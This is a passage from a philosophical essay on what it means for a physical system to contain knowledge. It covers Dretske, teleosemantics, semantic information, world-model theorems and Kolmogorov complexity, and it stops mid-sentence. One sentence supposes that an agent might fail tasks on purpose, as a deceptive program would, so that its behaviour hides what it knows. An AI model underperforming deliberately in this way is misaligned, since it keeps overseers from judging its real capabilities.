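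Dretske's definition doesn't require justification, so a dog or a frog can know things. It also deals with the Gettier cases. Nothing can carry the information that something is so unless it is so. Jones didn't get the job, so the president's assurance never carried the information that he would. James would have had the same view of the robot dog if the real dog hadn't been there, so his view doesn't carry the information that there is a dog in the field. The Informational Turn's *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* applies the same reasoning to someone who mistakes a dog for a sheep in a field where there happens to be a sheep.

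### Losing information in order to know

Dretske's distinction between analog and digital form applies to the data recorder. A record carries a fact in digital form if it carries no information about the thing in question beyond that fact and what follows from it. It carries the fact in analog form if it also carries more specific information. These terms have little to do with electronics. A film of the coast stored as ones and zeros still carries the harbour's position in analog form, because it also shows the surf and the clouds. The written "5" carries the position in digital form. It also implies that the harbour is in the eastern half and not in cove 1, but this is already part of the same fact.

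Dretske holds that perception delivers information in analog form, much as a photograph does. Someone who glances round a well-lit room and sees all 28 people in it has that number in the experience, but won't believe there were 28 without counting them. A two-year-old sees a daisy at least as well as an adult does, but sees it only as a flower, while the adult sees it as a daisy. Recognising something means extracting one fact from the experience and dropping the rest. A program that identifies the letter A must put capitals of every size, colour and slant into a single internal state, which discards those differences. If it passed along everything it received, it would be what Dretske calls "merely a sophisticated transducer", a device that converts signals from one form to another without recognising anything.

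That description fits the data recorder exactly. Making a chart from the film loses information, which was a problem for the correspondence account. Dretske would expect this loss, because an internal state that kept everything would not yet single out the fact that there is a harbour in cove 5.

The crew can keep the film, so information is lost only in the new record, which has the cove number without the clouds. Mutual information did not distinguish making a chart from duplicating the reels, but this loss does, because a duplicate keeps everything in the original without isolating any of it.

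Discarding information is not sufficient for knowledge. A light meter on the mast discards nearly everything about the coast except its brightness, and few people would say it knows anything. The sealed message is a harder case. The string in the envelope makes it certain which cove holds the harbour and carries nothing else about the coast, so it carries the harbour's position in digital form, just as the chart does. Dretske holds that information exists whether or not anyone knows how to extract it, so his distinction depends on what else a record carries, not on whether anyone can read it.

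Applied to the four records, the theory gives these results:

| Record | Information about where the harbour is | Form | Belief it has caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | Yes, if we hold the crew's care fixed | Digital | None yet |
| Film | Yes | Analog | None yet |
| Sealed message | Yes, if we hold the crew's care fixed | Digital | None, and no feasible way to cause one |
| Stone | Only if we hold the weather and other chance effects fixed | Analog | None |

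Only the last column concerns knowledge. The crew member who saw the harbour knew where it was. The chart could let somebody else find out, but on this theory the chart itself has no knowledge because it has no beliefs.

### Charts that are wrong

Dretske can't say that the content of a belief is simply the information it carries, because a belief, unlike information, can be false. He remarks that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. For example, the crew member in section one who counts coves from the wrong end writes "4" when the harbour is in cove 5, and anyone who reads the chart in the usual way sails to the wrong cove. Yet the chart has the full 3 bits of mutual information, and given a "4" it is certain that the harbour is in cove 5. Dretske can say that the readers don't know where the harbour is, because their belief is false, but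 he can't yet say that the chart is wrong. If a mark means whatever information it carries, then "4" on this chart means cove 5, the chart is perfect, and the readers have misread it.

Occasional mistakes cause a similar difficulty. Suppose another crew member counts correctly, but in fog sometimes takes cove 6 for cove 5. A "5" on this crew member's chart makes it certain only that the harbour is in cove 5 or cove 6. We could then conclude that "5" means "5 or 6", and that this crew member never makes a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. The entry's own example is a brain state that dogs normally cause, but that a fox can also cause in bad light. We want to say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog, but a purely causal theory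 gives no reason to prefer this to saying that the person has correctly identified a dog-or-fox.

Dretske's solution in 1981 was that a symbol means what it has the job of carrying information about. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to show water, even where a careless mapmaker has put it on dry land. The swapped chart is likewise wrong because sailors have agreed to count from the west. Nobody assigns jobs to brain states, so Dretske proposed that brain states acquire their jobs through learning. A child sees birds and other things, and an adult corrects the child's mistakes, until some internal state responds consistently to birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state has occurred without the information it developed to carry, and the child has a false belief.

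The learning has to fix exactly what the state is about. Every sample of water a child sees also contains oxygen atoms, so why hasn't the child learned the concept of oxygen? Dretske answers that we can test the child with air or rust, which contain oxygen but will not get the response the child gives to water. The feature of the signal that actually produces the response determines what the state is about.

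According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor objects that there is no principled point at which learning ends and use begins. Even if there were one, we would have to ask what would have happened during training in cases that didn't come up. If a fox in bad light had turned up the day before training ended, the learner would have responded to it too, so we might as well say that the learner acquired the concept of a dog-or-fox. The problem with replying that the teacher meant the learner to pick out dogs is that this explains the content of one mind by the content of another.

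### Function without a teacher

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske removed the teacher from his account. In the version that the philosopher Stephen Stich summarises, an internal state C at first only indicates some condition F and has no effect on a movement M. Conditioning then makes C cause M. For instance, if a rat gets food for pressing a lever only while a light is on, a state that indicates the light comes to cause the pressing because it indicates the light. From then on C has the function of indicating F, which makes it a representation of F and a belief, or something close to one.

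Biological need can also supply functions. A broken doorbell that rings by itself still means that somebody is at the button, because we installed it to signal that. Feser (2010) explains that Dretske looked for natural functions that would likewise allow for error, and used a marine bacterium as his example. Its magnetic sense steers it towards the oxygen-poor water it needs to survive, but a bar magnet can steer it the wrong way.

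But it isn't clear which function the state has. The encyclopedia article gives the example of rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Natural selection may have favoured these neurons for responding to dogs or for responding to anything that looks like a dog, since a rabbit that freezes at everything dog-like survives equally well. If the function is to detect things that look like dogs, a rabbit that freezes at a stuffed dog has made no mistake. A defender can reply that only real dogs eat rabbits, so dogs must figure in the explanation of why the neurons spread. But by the same reasoning, the content might be "predator" and not "dog". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites attempts by more than a dozen philosophers to settle such cases and concludes that the objection still has no satisfactory answer. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and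 adaptation*, argues that Dretske's combination of correlation and function does not produce representation, though he thinks aspects of the failure suggest a better theory.

Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, holds that a signal's meaning is determined by how its users respond to it. Vervet monkeys run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. On his account, a call is true when the response to it would help the monkey survive. This handles the swapped chart well. Readers who see "4" steer for the fourth cove from the west, which would be right if the harbour were there. It isn't, so the chart is false. If the readers also count from the east, they reach the harbour, and there is nothing wrong with the chart.

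Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that a mind could get something wrong in the same way every time. Perhaps objects have no colours, and our experience always misrepresents them as coloured. You could still find your car by looking for the red one. The theories discussed here can hardly count this harmless misrepresentation as an error, because they hold that a state's content depends on the conditions in which it works well. Artiga (2013), in *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics*, replies that function-based theories can accommodate most such cases, and that it is no fault if they rule out the rest.

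Artiga's answer seems right for a sailor who always writes and reads in the same private code, since the sailor gets to the harbour. It is less convincing where a consistent mistake would show up later. The encyclopedia article describes a creature that represents heaviness as a property objects have in themselves. This works perfectly on Earth, but the creature would wrongly expect a rock that is heavy on Earth to be hard to lift on the Moon.

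So Dretske can use function to distinguish a wrong chart from a chart in an unfamiliar code, which he could not do with information alone. This works best where there are conventions or users to appeal to. For a state inside an animal, it shows that error is possible but not which states are errors.

### Finding the believer

Dretske defines knowledge partly in terms of beliefs, which we can't take as given in answering Flint's question. But he tries to construct beliefs out of information, learning and the control of behaviour, which Flint's requirements allow. His definition of information also refers to what the receiver already knows, which looks circular. Dretske replies that we can apply the definition again to that earlier knowledge, and so on until we reach information that depends on no prior knowledge. Scarantino says that, as far as he knows, nobody has spelled out how this would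 work.

The construction of belief has a similar gap. To apply it to a Game of Life board, we would need to find a state that responds to a single fact across many different inputs, and check that it came to influence some behaviour because it indicated that fact. But we would first have to decide where the learner ends and its surroundings begin, so that we could tell which changes on the board were learning and which were behaviour. In Dretske's examples, the organism is always already picked out.

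## Knowledge as what fits action to the world

Dretske came to explain belief partly through behaviour. The action account of knowledge starts from behaviour, and holds that a system gains knowledge when something it picks up from its surroundings makes its actions suit those surroundings better. Flint says he had always compared his earlier definitions with this informal standard, and he tries to turn it into a definition.

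The account separates the records aboard the ship much better than mutual information did. Suppose a thousand ships have surveyed a thousand coasts, each with its harbour in a random cove, and every ship has come home with a chart, a film, a sealed message and a stone. New crews go back, steer by the charts, and all find the harbour at the first attempt. If the charts are shuffled among the ships before they leave, only about one crew in eight does. Shuffling the films, messages or stones makes no difference, because nobody steers by them. The account also explains why it is worth making a chart from the film. The chart adds no mutual information to the ship, but it lets the crew find the harbour.

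One of Flint's readers put a similar idea in the language of economics. In this version, an agent chooses an action for every possible state of the world, and a lack of information is a constraint that forces it to choose the same action in states it can't tell apart. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to work them in the same way. A piece of paper with a different symbol for each kind removes the constraint. Similarly, a chart lets a crew pick a different cove for each of the eight possible coasts, when otherwise it would have to pick one cove for all of them.

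### Knowledge as commitment

Fitting actions to one state of the world usually makes them unsuitable for others. In Flint's example, a computer scans the sky for a satellite, combines noisy radio signals into an estimate of its position, and then transmits a message. It has enough power to transmit only once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the satellite may be in any of eight sectors, and that the computer starts with an 80% chance of eventually reaching it, whichever sector it is in. Just before transmitting, the computer has settled on sector 5. If the satellite is there, success is almost certain. If someone moved the satellite to another sector at that moment, the message would miss. The computer has made no mistake, but its chance of success, averaged over all eight sectors, has fallen from 80% to about 12%.

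Flint finds this counter-intuitive, because we tend to think that knowledge makes us more flexible, so he considers a case where it clearly does. Someone from an isolated community without technology learns to use a search engine, and can now find food, housing and health care. This person's prospects improve in many possible worlds, but get worse in every world where search engines exist and give wrong answers. Flint adds that far more physical arrangements of the world contain inaccurate search engines than accurate ones. It isn't obvious how to count such arrangements, but his argument doesn't depend on the count, because how well this person gets by now depends heavily on the accuracy of search engines, which made no difference before.

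Knowledge can't just be sensitivity to the state of the world, though. A transmitter that has rusted in place while pointing at sector 5 is as sensitive to the satellite's position as the computer is, but only the computer would have pointed elsewhere if the satellite had been elsewhere.

### Moving the system to another environment

Flint's test takes account of this by comparing a system with itself. It has four steps.

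1. Put the system in some environment and let it run until a chosen moment.
2. At that moment, move it to a different environment, with its internal state unchanged, and measure how well it performs there.
3. Put the same system in the second environment from the start, and measure its performance again.
4. Repeat this for many environments similar to the original one.

The system has accumulated knowledge to the extent that it does systematically worse after being moved to a new place than if it had started there. By this measure, the rusted transmitter has accumulated none, because it performs the same whether it was moved there or started there.

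Flint applies the test to three go-karts. The first uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans for it. The second drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. The third drives the same way as the second but also stores the data from all its sensors on a hard drive. As each kart enters a right turn, somebody freezes the world and replaces the turn with a left one. The results might be as follows, using invented lap times.

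| Kart | Lap with the left turn there from the start | Lap with the left turn swapped in | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipates turns | 40 s | 44 s | 4 s |
| Bumps along the wall | 60 s | 60 s | 0 s |
| Bumps along the wall and records everything | 60 s | 60 s | 0 s |

The kart that anticipates turns loses time because it is already partly committed to a right turn, but it is still the fastest of the three. The kart with the hard drive has the most mutual information with the track, which made it a counterexample to the correspondence definitions, but it scores zero here because the recordings don't affect its driving.

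The test also has false positives. Suppose a circuit with tight corners gradually bends the steering of the kart that bumps along the wall, and the bent steering slows it by 3 seconds a lap on any circuit. On a gentle circuit, which doesn't bend the steering, the kart would take 60 seconds a lap if it had always driven there, but 63 if we moved it there from the tight circuit. By Flint's test, the kart has 3 seconds' worth of knowledge of the tight circuit, although the circuit has only damaged it.

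We can correct for this by also moving karts in the other direction. Let $T(h,e)$ be the lap time on circuit $e$ of a kart whose history is on circuit $h$, and add up the losses from both moves:

$$[T(A,B) - T(B,B)] + [T(B,A) - T(A,A)].$$

If a straight kart takes 70 seconds on the tight circuit and a bent one takes 73, the sum is (63 − 60) + (70 − 73) = 0. The kart that anticipates turns would lose 4 seconds in each direction, so its total is 8.

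But a bend can also be useful. Suppose that right-hand corners bend the steering to the right and left-hand corners bend it to the left. The kart then gets faster on the kind of circuit it has been driven on and slower on the other kind, so it scores in both directions, as a kart that had learned something would. Flint already counts the genome as knowledge, so perhaps the bent steering rod is knowledge of which way the corners go, but then a suntan is knowledge of sunny weather. The test seems to measure adaptation in general, which includes knowledge but also much that few people would call knowledge.

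It also gives a score to the whole kart, whereas Flint's original question was about a region. Another of his readers suggested conditions that would link the knowledge to a particular object and a particular subject. A helmsman uses the knowledge that a map has about a coast if

- changing the map would change the steering,
- the ship would reach its destination from fewer starting conditions if the helmsman ignored the map,
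- seeing the coast as well as the map would add little, and
- seeing the coast would add a lot if there were no map.

The last two conditions make the knowledge specifically about the coast. Fuel also helps the ship to arrive, but a view of the coast can't replace fuel. The suntan fails the first condition if we don't count what skin does in sunlight as behaviour. The usefully bent steering rod still meets all four conditions.

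### Information that keeps a system in existence

A formal theory on similar lines already existed. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to go on existing. They divide the world into a system, with state $X_t$ at time $t$, and its environment, with state $Y_t$. The two start with a joint distribution $p(x_0,y_0)$ and interact until time $\tau$. A viability function $V$ then measures how far the system still exists. Their choice is the negative of the system's entropy at that time:

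$$V = -H(X_\tau).$$

Kolchinsky and Wolpert choose entropy because living things occupy a tiny part of the space of possible arrangements of their atoms. They cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ possible arrangements for every living one. A system with high entropy could be in any of so many arrangements that it is very unlikely to be in a living one. Low entropy is therefore necessary for survival but not sufficient. They point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so one could become the other without the measure changing.

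To find out what the system's information is worth, they replace the joint distribution by the product $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$. This keeps the same systems and the same environments but pairs them at random, as with the shuffled charts. The value of information is the resulting loss of viability:

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}.$$

Their examples are a rock, a hurricane and a bird. If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to turn to dust within a year, so a rock's information has almost no value. If we move hurricanes around the summertime Caribbean, they still have warm water below and cool air above, so an hour later they are much as they would have been. But if we swap birds that remember where they hid food in the forest, they can't find their food, and more of them die within the year. The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that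 senses food and swims away from it would do better with no information.

The result for the hurricane depends on what we include in the initial distribution. If the distribution covered calm air over cold seas as well as hurricanes over warm ones, randomly pairing air with sea would put some hurricanes over cold water, where they would weaken. A hurricane's presence would then be information about the sea below it, and this information might help sustain the hurricane. This is the suntan problem again, since nobody thinks a hurricane knows the temperature of the sea.

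### Separating useful bits from useless ones

Complete scrambling measures how much all the information together contributes to survival, but not which part of it matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a system with 1,001 bits of information about its environment, where one bit gives the location of food and the other thousand have no effect on survival. The kart with the hard drive is an extreme case of this.

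They find the useful part by scrambling selectively. A function $\varphi$ sorts the states of the environment into groups, and random pairing then takes place only within each group. The system keeps its information about which group it is in, but loses any finer information. For each amount of information kept, we can look for the grouping that preserves the most viability. Plotting the results gives the information/viability curve. Semantic information is the smallest amount that preserves the original viability in full:

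$$S = \min_{\varphi} I(X_0;\varphi(Y_0)) \quad \text{such that} \quad V_\varphi = V_{\text{actual}}.$$

They calculate it for a simple simulated agent. Food is in one of five places in a row, with equal probability, and the agent starts in the middle, at place 3. It has exact information about the food's location, which amounts to $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. It heads for the food and eats as soon as it is within one place of it. If the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so confusing these places does no harm. Grouping them together leaves 1.37 bits, and any further scrambling reduces viability. The value of the full 2.32 bits is about 22.1 bits of entropy, because an agent that misses the food ends up in a dead state with high entropy. This is about 9.5 bits of viability per bit of information.

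Real food can make the ratio far larger. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger with a million joules of energy in one of two places, and a system that has time to visit only one. Without the one bit that gives the hamburger's location, the system gets half a million joules less on average. At room temperature, that much energy could in principle remove more than $10^{26}$ bits of entropy.

The 1.37 bits measure how much information this agent needs given how it behaves, which is more than the task requires. An agent built to go right when the food is in place 5 and left otherwise would always eat with only 0.72 bits. So a badly designed agent can have more semantic information than a well-designed one that does equally well.

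The amount of semantic information also depends on where we draw the boundary between the system and its environment, how long we wait, and which initial distribution we use. Over one minute, for example, the bird's memory of its hidden food has no value. We must also choose a viability function, a measure of correlation and a way of scrambling. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist sets the viability function, which leaves open whether usefulness can be defined without somebody choosing a goal. They suggest choosing the boundary, timescale and initial distribution that yield the most semantic information. This might be a way to identify the agents in a physical system automatically, as Flint's shipping container example requires, but they leave the idea to future work.

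### Foragers and bacteria

Later models have calculated semantic information for systems that sense their environment as they go. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) simulates a forager that burns fuel as it crosses a plane, with its expected lifetime as the viability function. The forager can detect food within a distance $R$ and collect it within a shorter distance $r$. When it detects food, it turns and moves towards the food until it has collected some. The paper measures information by transfer entropy, which is how much knowing the environment's present state reduces uncertainty about the system's next state when the system's own present state is already known.

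They then added noise to the sensor, so that the forager's heading was wrong by a random angle of up to $\eta$ times 180 degrees in either direction. Each detection supplied $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Expected lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, then fell steeply.

Geometry explains where the threshold is. If food is at distance $R$ and the heading is wrong by an angle $\theta$, the forager passes within $R\sin\theta$ of it, and misses it if this is more than $r$. The critical noise level is therefore

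$$\eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{R}.$$

If the forager can reach half as far as it can sense, it can tolerate errors of up to 30 degrees, so it needs $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits per detection. If it can reach only a tenth as far as it can sense, it needs about 5 bits. Its speed and how fast it burns fuel don't affect the threshold, and the simulations confirmed it for six speeds and four search strategies.

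The model also shows a problem with the definition. Even below the threshold, a small error makes the forager travel slightly further to its food, which slightly shortens its life. The original definition allows no loss of viability, so the forager needs a perfect sensor, which would supply infinitely many bits. In practice, we have to specify how much loss to tolerate. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), which models a bacterium with up to nine receptors, does this by finding the least information that achieves a stated percentage of the maximum viability. Three receptors are enough in the hardest environment, and four in two easier ones.

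These results come from interventions. A correlation between information and survival would be weaker evidence, because something else might cause both. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), a model of plants that regulate a planet's climate, also found that viability levelled off once the plants were sufficiently correlated with their environment. But the paper doesn't claim a strict threshold, because it didn't test what would happen without those correlations.

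A more basic objection is that survival is too narrow a standard. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) asks us to suppose that the Buddha would have lived just as long without his teachings. Scrambling them would then have left his viability unchanged, but it would have changed the history of the world. The paper proposes to measure how much scrambling alters the future path of the larger system. This correctly counts the Buddha's teachings as knowledge, but any such measure has to discount ordinary chaos. Moving a few atoms in the stone on deck could also change the future a great deal, because weather can amplify tiny differences.

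### What the knowledge is about

So far the account measures how much a system knows. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to determine the content of its beliefs, now called success semantics. In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), he imagined a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so we can say that the chicken believes they are poisonous, and that its belief is true if they are. In general, a belief's truth condition is whatever must be true for the actions based on it to succeed. Papineau's account of the monkeys' alarm calls applies much the same idea to signals. For the kart that anticipates turns, the state that makes it steer right is true if the track turns right.

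Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define the content of a system's state as the probability of each state of the environment, given the system's state, after all the useless information has been scrambled away. The food-seeking agent shows that this definition can disagree with Ramsey's. When the agent is in the state in which it heads for place 2, the content by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition is that the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability. But an agent that heads for place 2 will also find food in place 1, because it will come within one place of it. So on Ramsey's view, the content is only that the food isn't in place 5.

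Both answers differ from the one the agent's designer would give, which is "the food is in place 2". A defender of Ramsey can reply that we have looked at only one use of the state. If the agent also used it to aim a camera at the food, the photograph would show food only if the food was in place 2. The more actions depend on a belief, the more precisely their joint success determines its content.

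### Competence at many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem about agents with many goals. If an agent is good enough at a wide range of tasks, we can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. They define a world model as an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They make the following assumptions.

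- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent sees the full state of the environment, and its choices are not random.
- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. The number $n$ is its depth.
- For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

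It then follows that the agent's choices determine a model with

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose we want to discover how often the current lets a ship through when its automatic pilot turns to port in a certain channel, and the true figure is 30%. We give the pilot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways over 100 attempts. It can hoist a red flag first and then get through at most $r$ times, or hoist a blue flag first and then get through more than $r$ times. If $r$ is 10, a good pilot will hoist the blue flag, and if $r$ is 50, the red one. An optimal pilot switches at about $r = 30$, the median number of successes, so we can infer the probability from where it switches. A suboptimal pilot may switch a little early or late.

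For a probability of 0.3, a failure rate $\delta$ of 10% and goals of depth 100, the formula gives an estimate with an error of at most about 0.07. At depth 10,000, the maximum error falls to about 0.007, and it is only about 0.02 even if $\delta$ is 90%.

Richens and colleagues also prove that we can't learn anything about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

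The test used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents broke the competence assumption because they failed completely at some goals at every depth. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

Other researchers have since relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of their environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that agents perform well on average. For agents with a partial view, he shows that their memory must differ between histories that lead to clearly different predictions. He also notes that no such theorem can show that an agent makes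 distinctions its goals never test.

The competence assumption is still demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent chooses by looking only at the goal and the present state, and isn't optimal, no failure rate below 100% can hold for goals of every depth. Intuitively, small mistakes compound. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at each step does only about 37% as well over a hundred steps. So we can't take a fixed $\delta$ and get an accurate model by letting $n$ grow. Lu and colleagues instead certify parts of the model one at a time, because an agent can succeed while being completely wrong about parts of the world that don't matter for its tasks.

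Within these limits, the theorem supports one of Flint's requirements, that anything exerting goal-directed influence over the future must accumulate knowledge. But Flint meant this to apply to any physical system, while the theorem assumes an agent that can receive goals. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues say that they haven't shown that the agent uses such a model to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what it knows.

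An agent can have an accurate model and still perform badly, so the converse doesn't follow. Richens and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes errors in planning. The agent might also have no way to act on its model, or might fail on purpose, as Flint feared a deceptive program would. Poor performance is therefore much weaker evidence of ignorance than good performance on enough tasks is of knowledge. A robot vacuum cleaner with a detailed model of human psychology could pass every test of its cleaning without its choices revealing anything about that model.

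## Whether a short decoding program marks knowledge

If a robot vacuum cleaner can have a model of human psychology that its behaviour doesn't reveal, we would have to find the model by examining its memory. That requires a decoder, a procedure that turns a physical state into answers about the world. But if we may use any decoder, we can find any model in any memory, just as we could match a row of eight pebbles to any coast by choosing which pebble stood for which cove. A natural remedy is to penalise a record for the length of its decoder, so that we don't credit the pebbles with information we put into the decoder ourselves.

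### Reading anything into anything

Philosophers of mind met this problem when they asked what makes a physical thing run a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a "simple mapping account", on which a thing performs a computation if we can match its successive physical states to the successive steps of the computation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on this account, every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a device with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next.

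Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* He considers a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Light and gravity from the rock's changing surroundings keep affecting it, so it is never in the same total state twice. We can therefore call every state it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and every state in the other three minutes B. Under these names, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton would, and we could have chosen names to fit any other sequence.

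John Searle similarly concluded that an object such as a wall would run any program under some description. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson imagines trying to get chess moves out of a waterfall in this way, and objects because of how much computing the translation would need.

The same trick makes the stone on our ship count as a chart. When the ship comes home, the stone is in some exact physical state, and a decoder with the single instruction "if the stone is in this state, answer 5" gives the correct harbour.

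Chalmers objects that such a mapping describes only what actually happened. He requires that if the rock had been in any of its A states, however it got there, a B state would have followed. Mutual information over many runs rests on a similar idea. His requirement excludes the one-line decoder for the stone, but Chalmers shows that it is still easy to meet. Any object with a clock (a part that reliably goes through a series of states) and a dial (a part that keeps whatever setting it has) implements every automaton that takes no input.

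For automata that take input, the object also needs the right outputs and a complete record of its inputs. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero whatever number we give it with one that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If we attach a dial and a recorder to the first machine, we can map each possible recording to the state the second machine would have reached after the same inputs. The first machine then counts as testing for primes.

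The film on our ship is a recorder of this kind. Different coasts always produce different films, so a mapping from films to harbours can hold on every voyage, even though all the recognising of harbours happens in the mapping. Chalmers also requires that separate parts of the object correspond to separate parts of the computation and affect each other in the same way. This greatly reduces the number of things that compute, but it doesn't help with a chart in a drawer, which computes nothing and is still a good record of the coast.

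According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested restricting the mapping so that the physical states we group together must be similar to one another. This would exclude the sealed message, because two strings that both open to 5 have nothing obvious in common. But Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, instead proposes judging rival interpretations of a physical system by their simplicity.

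Several commenters on Flint's opening post had similar ideas about knowledge. Chris_Leong argued that a collection of particles represents something only within an interpretative frame, but said we could look for the simplest frame in which it represents certain facts. duck_master, who had defended mutual information, later suggested that a thing knows a fact if it contains a sufficiently simple representation of it, and that the knowledge is actionable if the representation is simple enough for an agent to act on. Chloe Thompson turned the idea into a formula.

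### The length of the shortest program

The standard measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced independently in the 1960s. Let $U$ be a universal computer, one that can run any program, with no limit on time or memory. The complexity of a string of digits $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that prints $x$ and stops. The conditional complexity of $x$ given $r$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when it has $r$ as input:

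$$K(x) = \min_p\{|p| : U(p) = x\}, \qquad K(x\mid r) = \min_p\{|p| : U(p,r) = x\}.$$

A row of ten thousand ones has low complexity because a short program can print "1" in a loop. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. But most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show by counting in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. There are fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, so among strings of a given length, fewer than one in $2^k$ has a program more than $k$ bits shorter than itself.

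The value of $K(x)$ depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program in one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it, and the translator has the same length whatever $x$ is. If the translator takes a few thousand bits, the choice of language has little effect on the result for a string of a million bits. But it matters a great deal for our 3-bit harbour, because we could design a language in which the shortest possible program prints "5". The theory is therefore not useful for a single cove number, and we need a longer description of the coast.

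No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That string would then have a short program, which contradicts its high complexity. In practice, people estimate $K(x)$ with compression software such as gzip, which can show that a string has a short description but not that it lacks one.

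Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in individual objects. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) quotes him as saying that probabilities suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it isn't clear how to apply them to a novel. He also says that a map gives us a good deal of information about a region of the earth's surface, though the fine structure of its paper and ink has no relation to the fine structure of the ground.

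Thompson's proposal was that the knowledge a region in state $r$ contains about $x$ is

$$K(x) - K(x\mid r),$$

the number of bits by which having $r$ shortens the description of $x$. Kolmogorov had already called this difference the information in one string about another, according to *Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* (2019). Thompson hoped that it would measure how usable the information is. Her example was a go-kart that has driven around an area collecting sensor readings. The readings may determine which road a left turn leads to, but we need a longer algorithm to get the answer from them than from a map.

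### A million points on the shore

Suppose the crew survey the shore at a million points, writing 1 for rock and 0 for sand. Suppose also that the sequence has no more pattern than coin tosses, so $K(x)$ is about a million bits. The table gives scores for a single voyage, with invented decoder lengths.

| Record $r$ | What the shortest decoder does | $K(x\mid r)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart listing the digits in order | Copies them | 100 | 999,900 |
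| Chart with 1 and 0 swapped throughout | Copies them and swaps them back | 120 | 999,880 |
| Film | Finds each point in the frames and tells rock from sand | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Sealed copy of the chart | Searches for the private key | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| A million black and white pebbles from elsewhere | Contains the whole coast and ignores the pebbles | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The last row is the proposal's main success. We can still write a decoder that produces a description of this coast, or any other, from the pebbles, but the decoder has to be as long as the description itself, so using the pebbles doesn't make the program any shorter. The stone also does badly. If each of its ten million bonds carries about three millionths of a bit, as in the earlier example, the stone has at most about 30 bits of information about the shore, too little to distinguish from the constant.

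The formula also works on a single voyage, whereas mutual information needs a sample of them. Thompson saw this as an advantage, because it lets us ask whether an inscribed rock from outer space contains knowledge without finding out how the inscription got there. However, the formula also counts accidental matches. If somebody submits the same chart after every voyage, it gets a full score on the one coast that it fits, like Russell's stopped clock at the right time of day. Accidental matches hardly matter when the description is long enough, because an unrelated record has less than about one chance in $2^k$ of scoring more than $k$ bits. A score of 100 bits is therefore strong evidence that something connects the record with the coast.

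The proposal fails for the sealed message. Suppose the crew's software makes each pair of keys from a random 256-bit starting number. A decoder can then work as follows.

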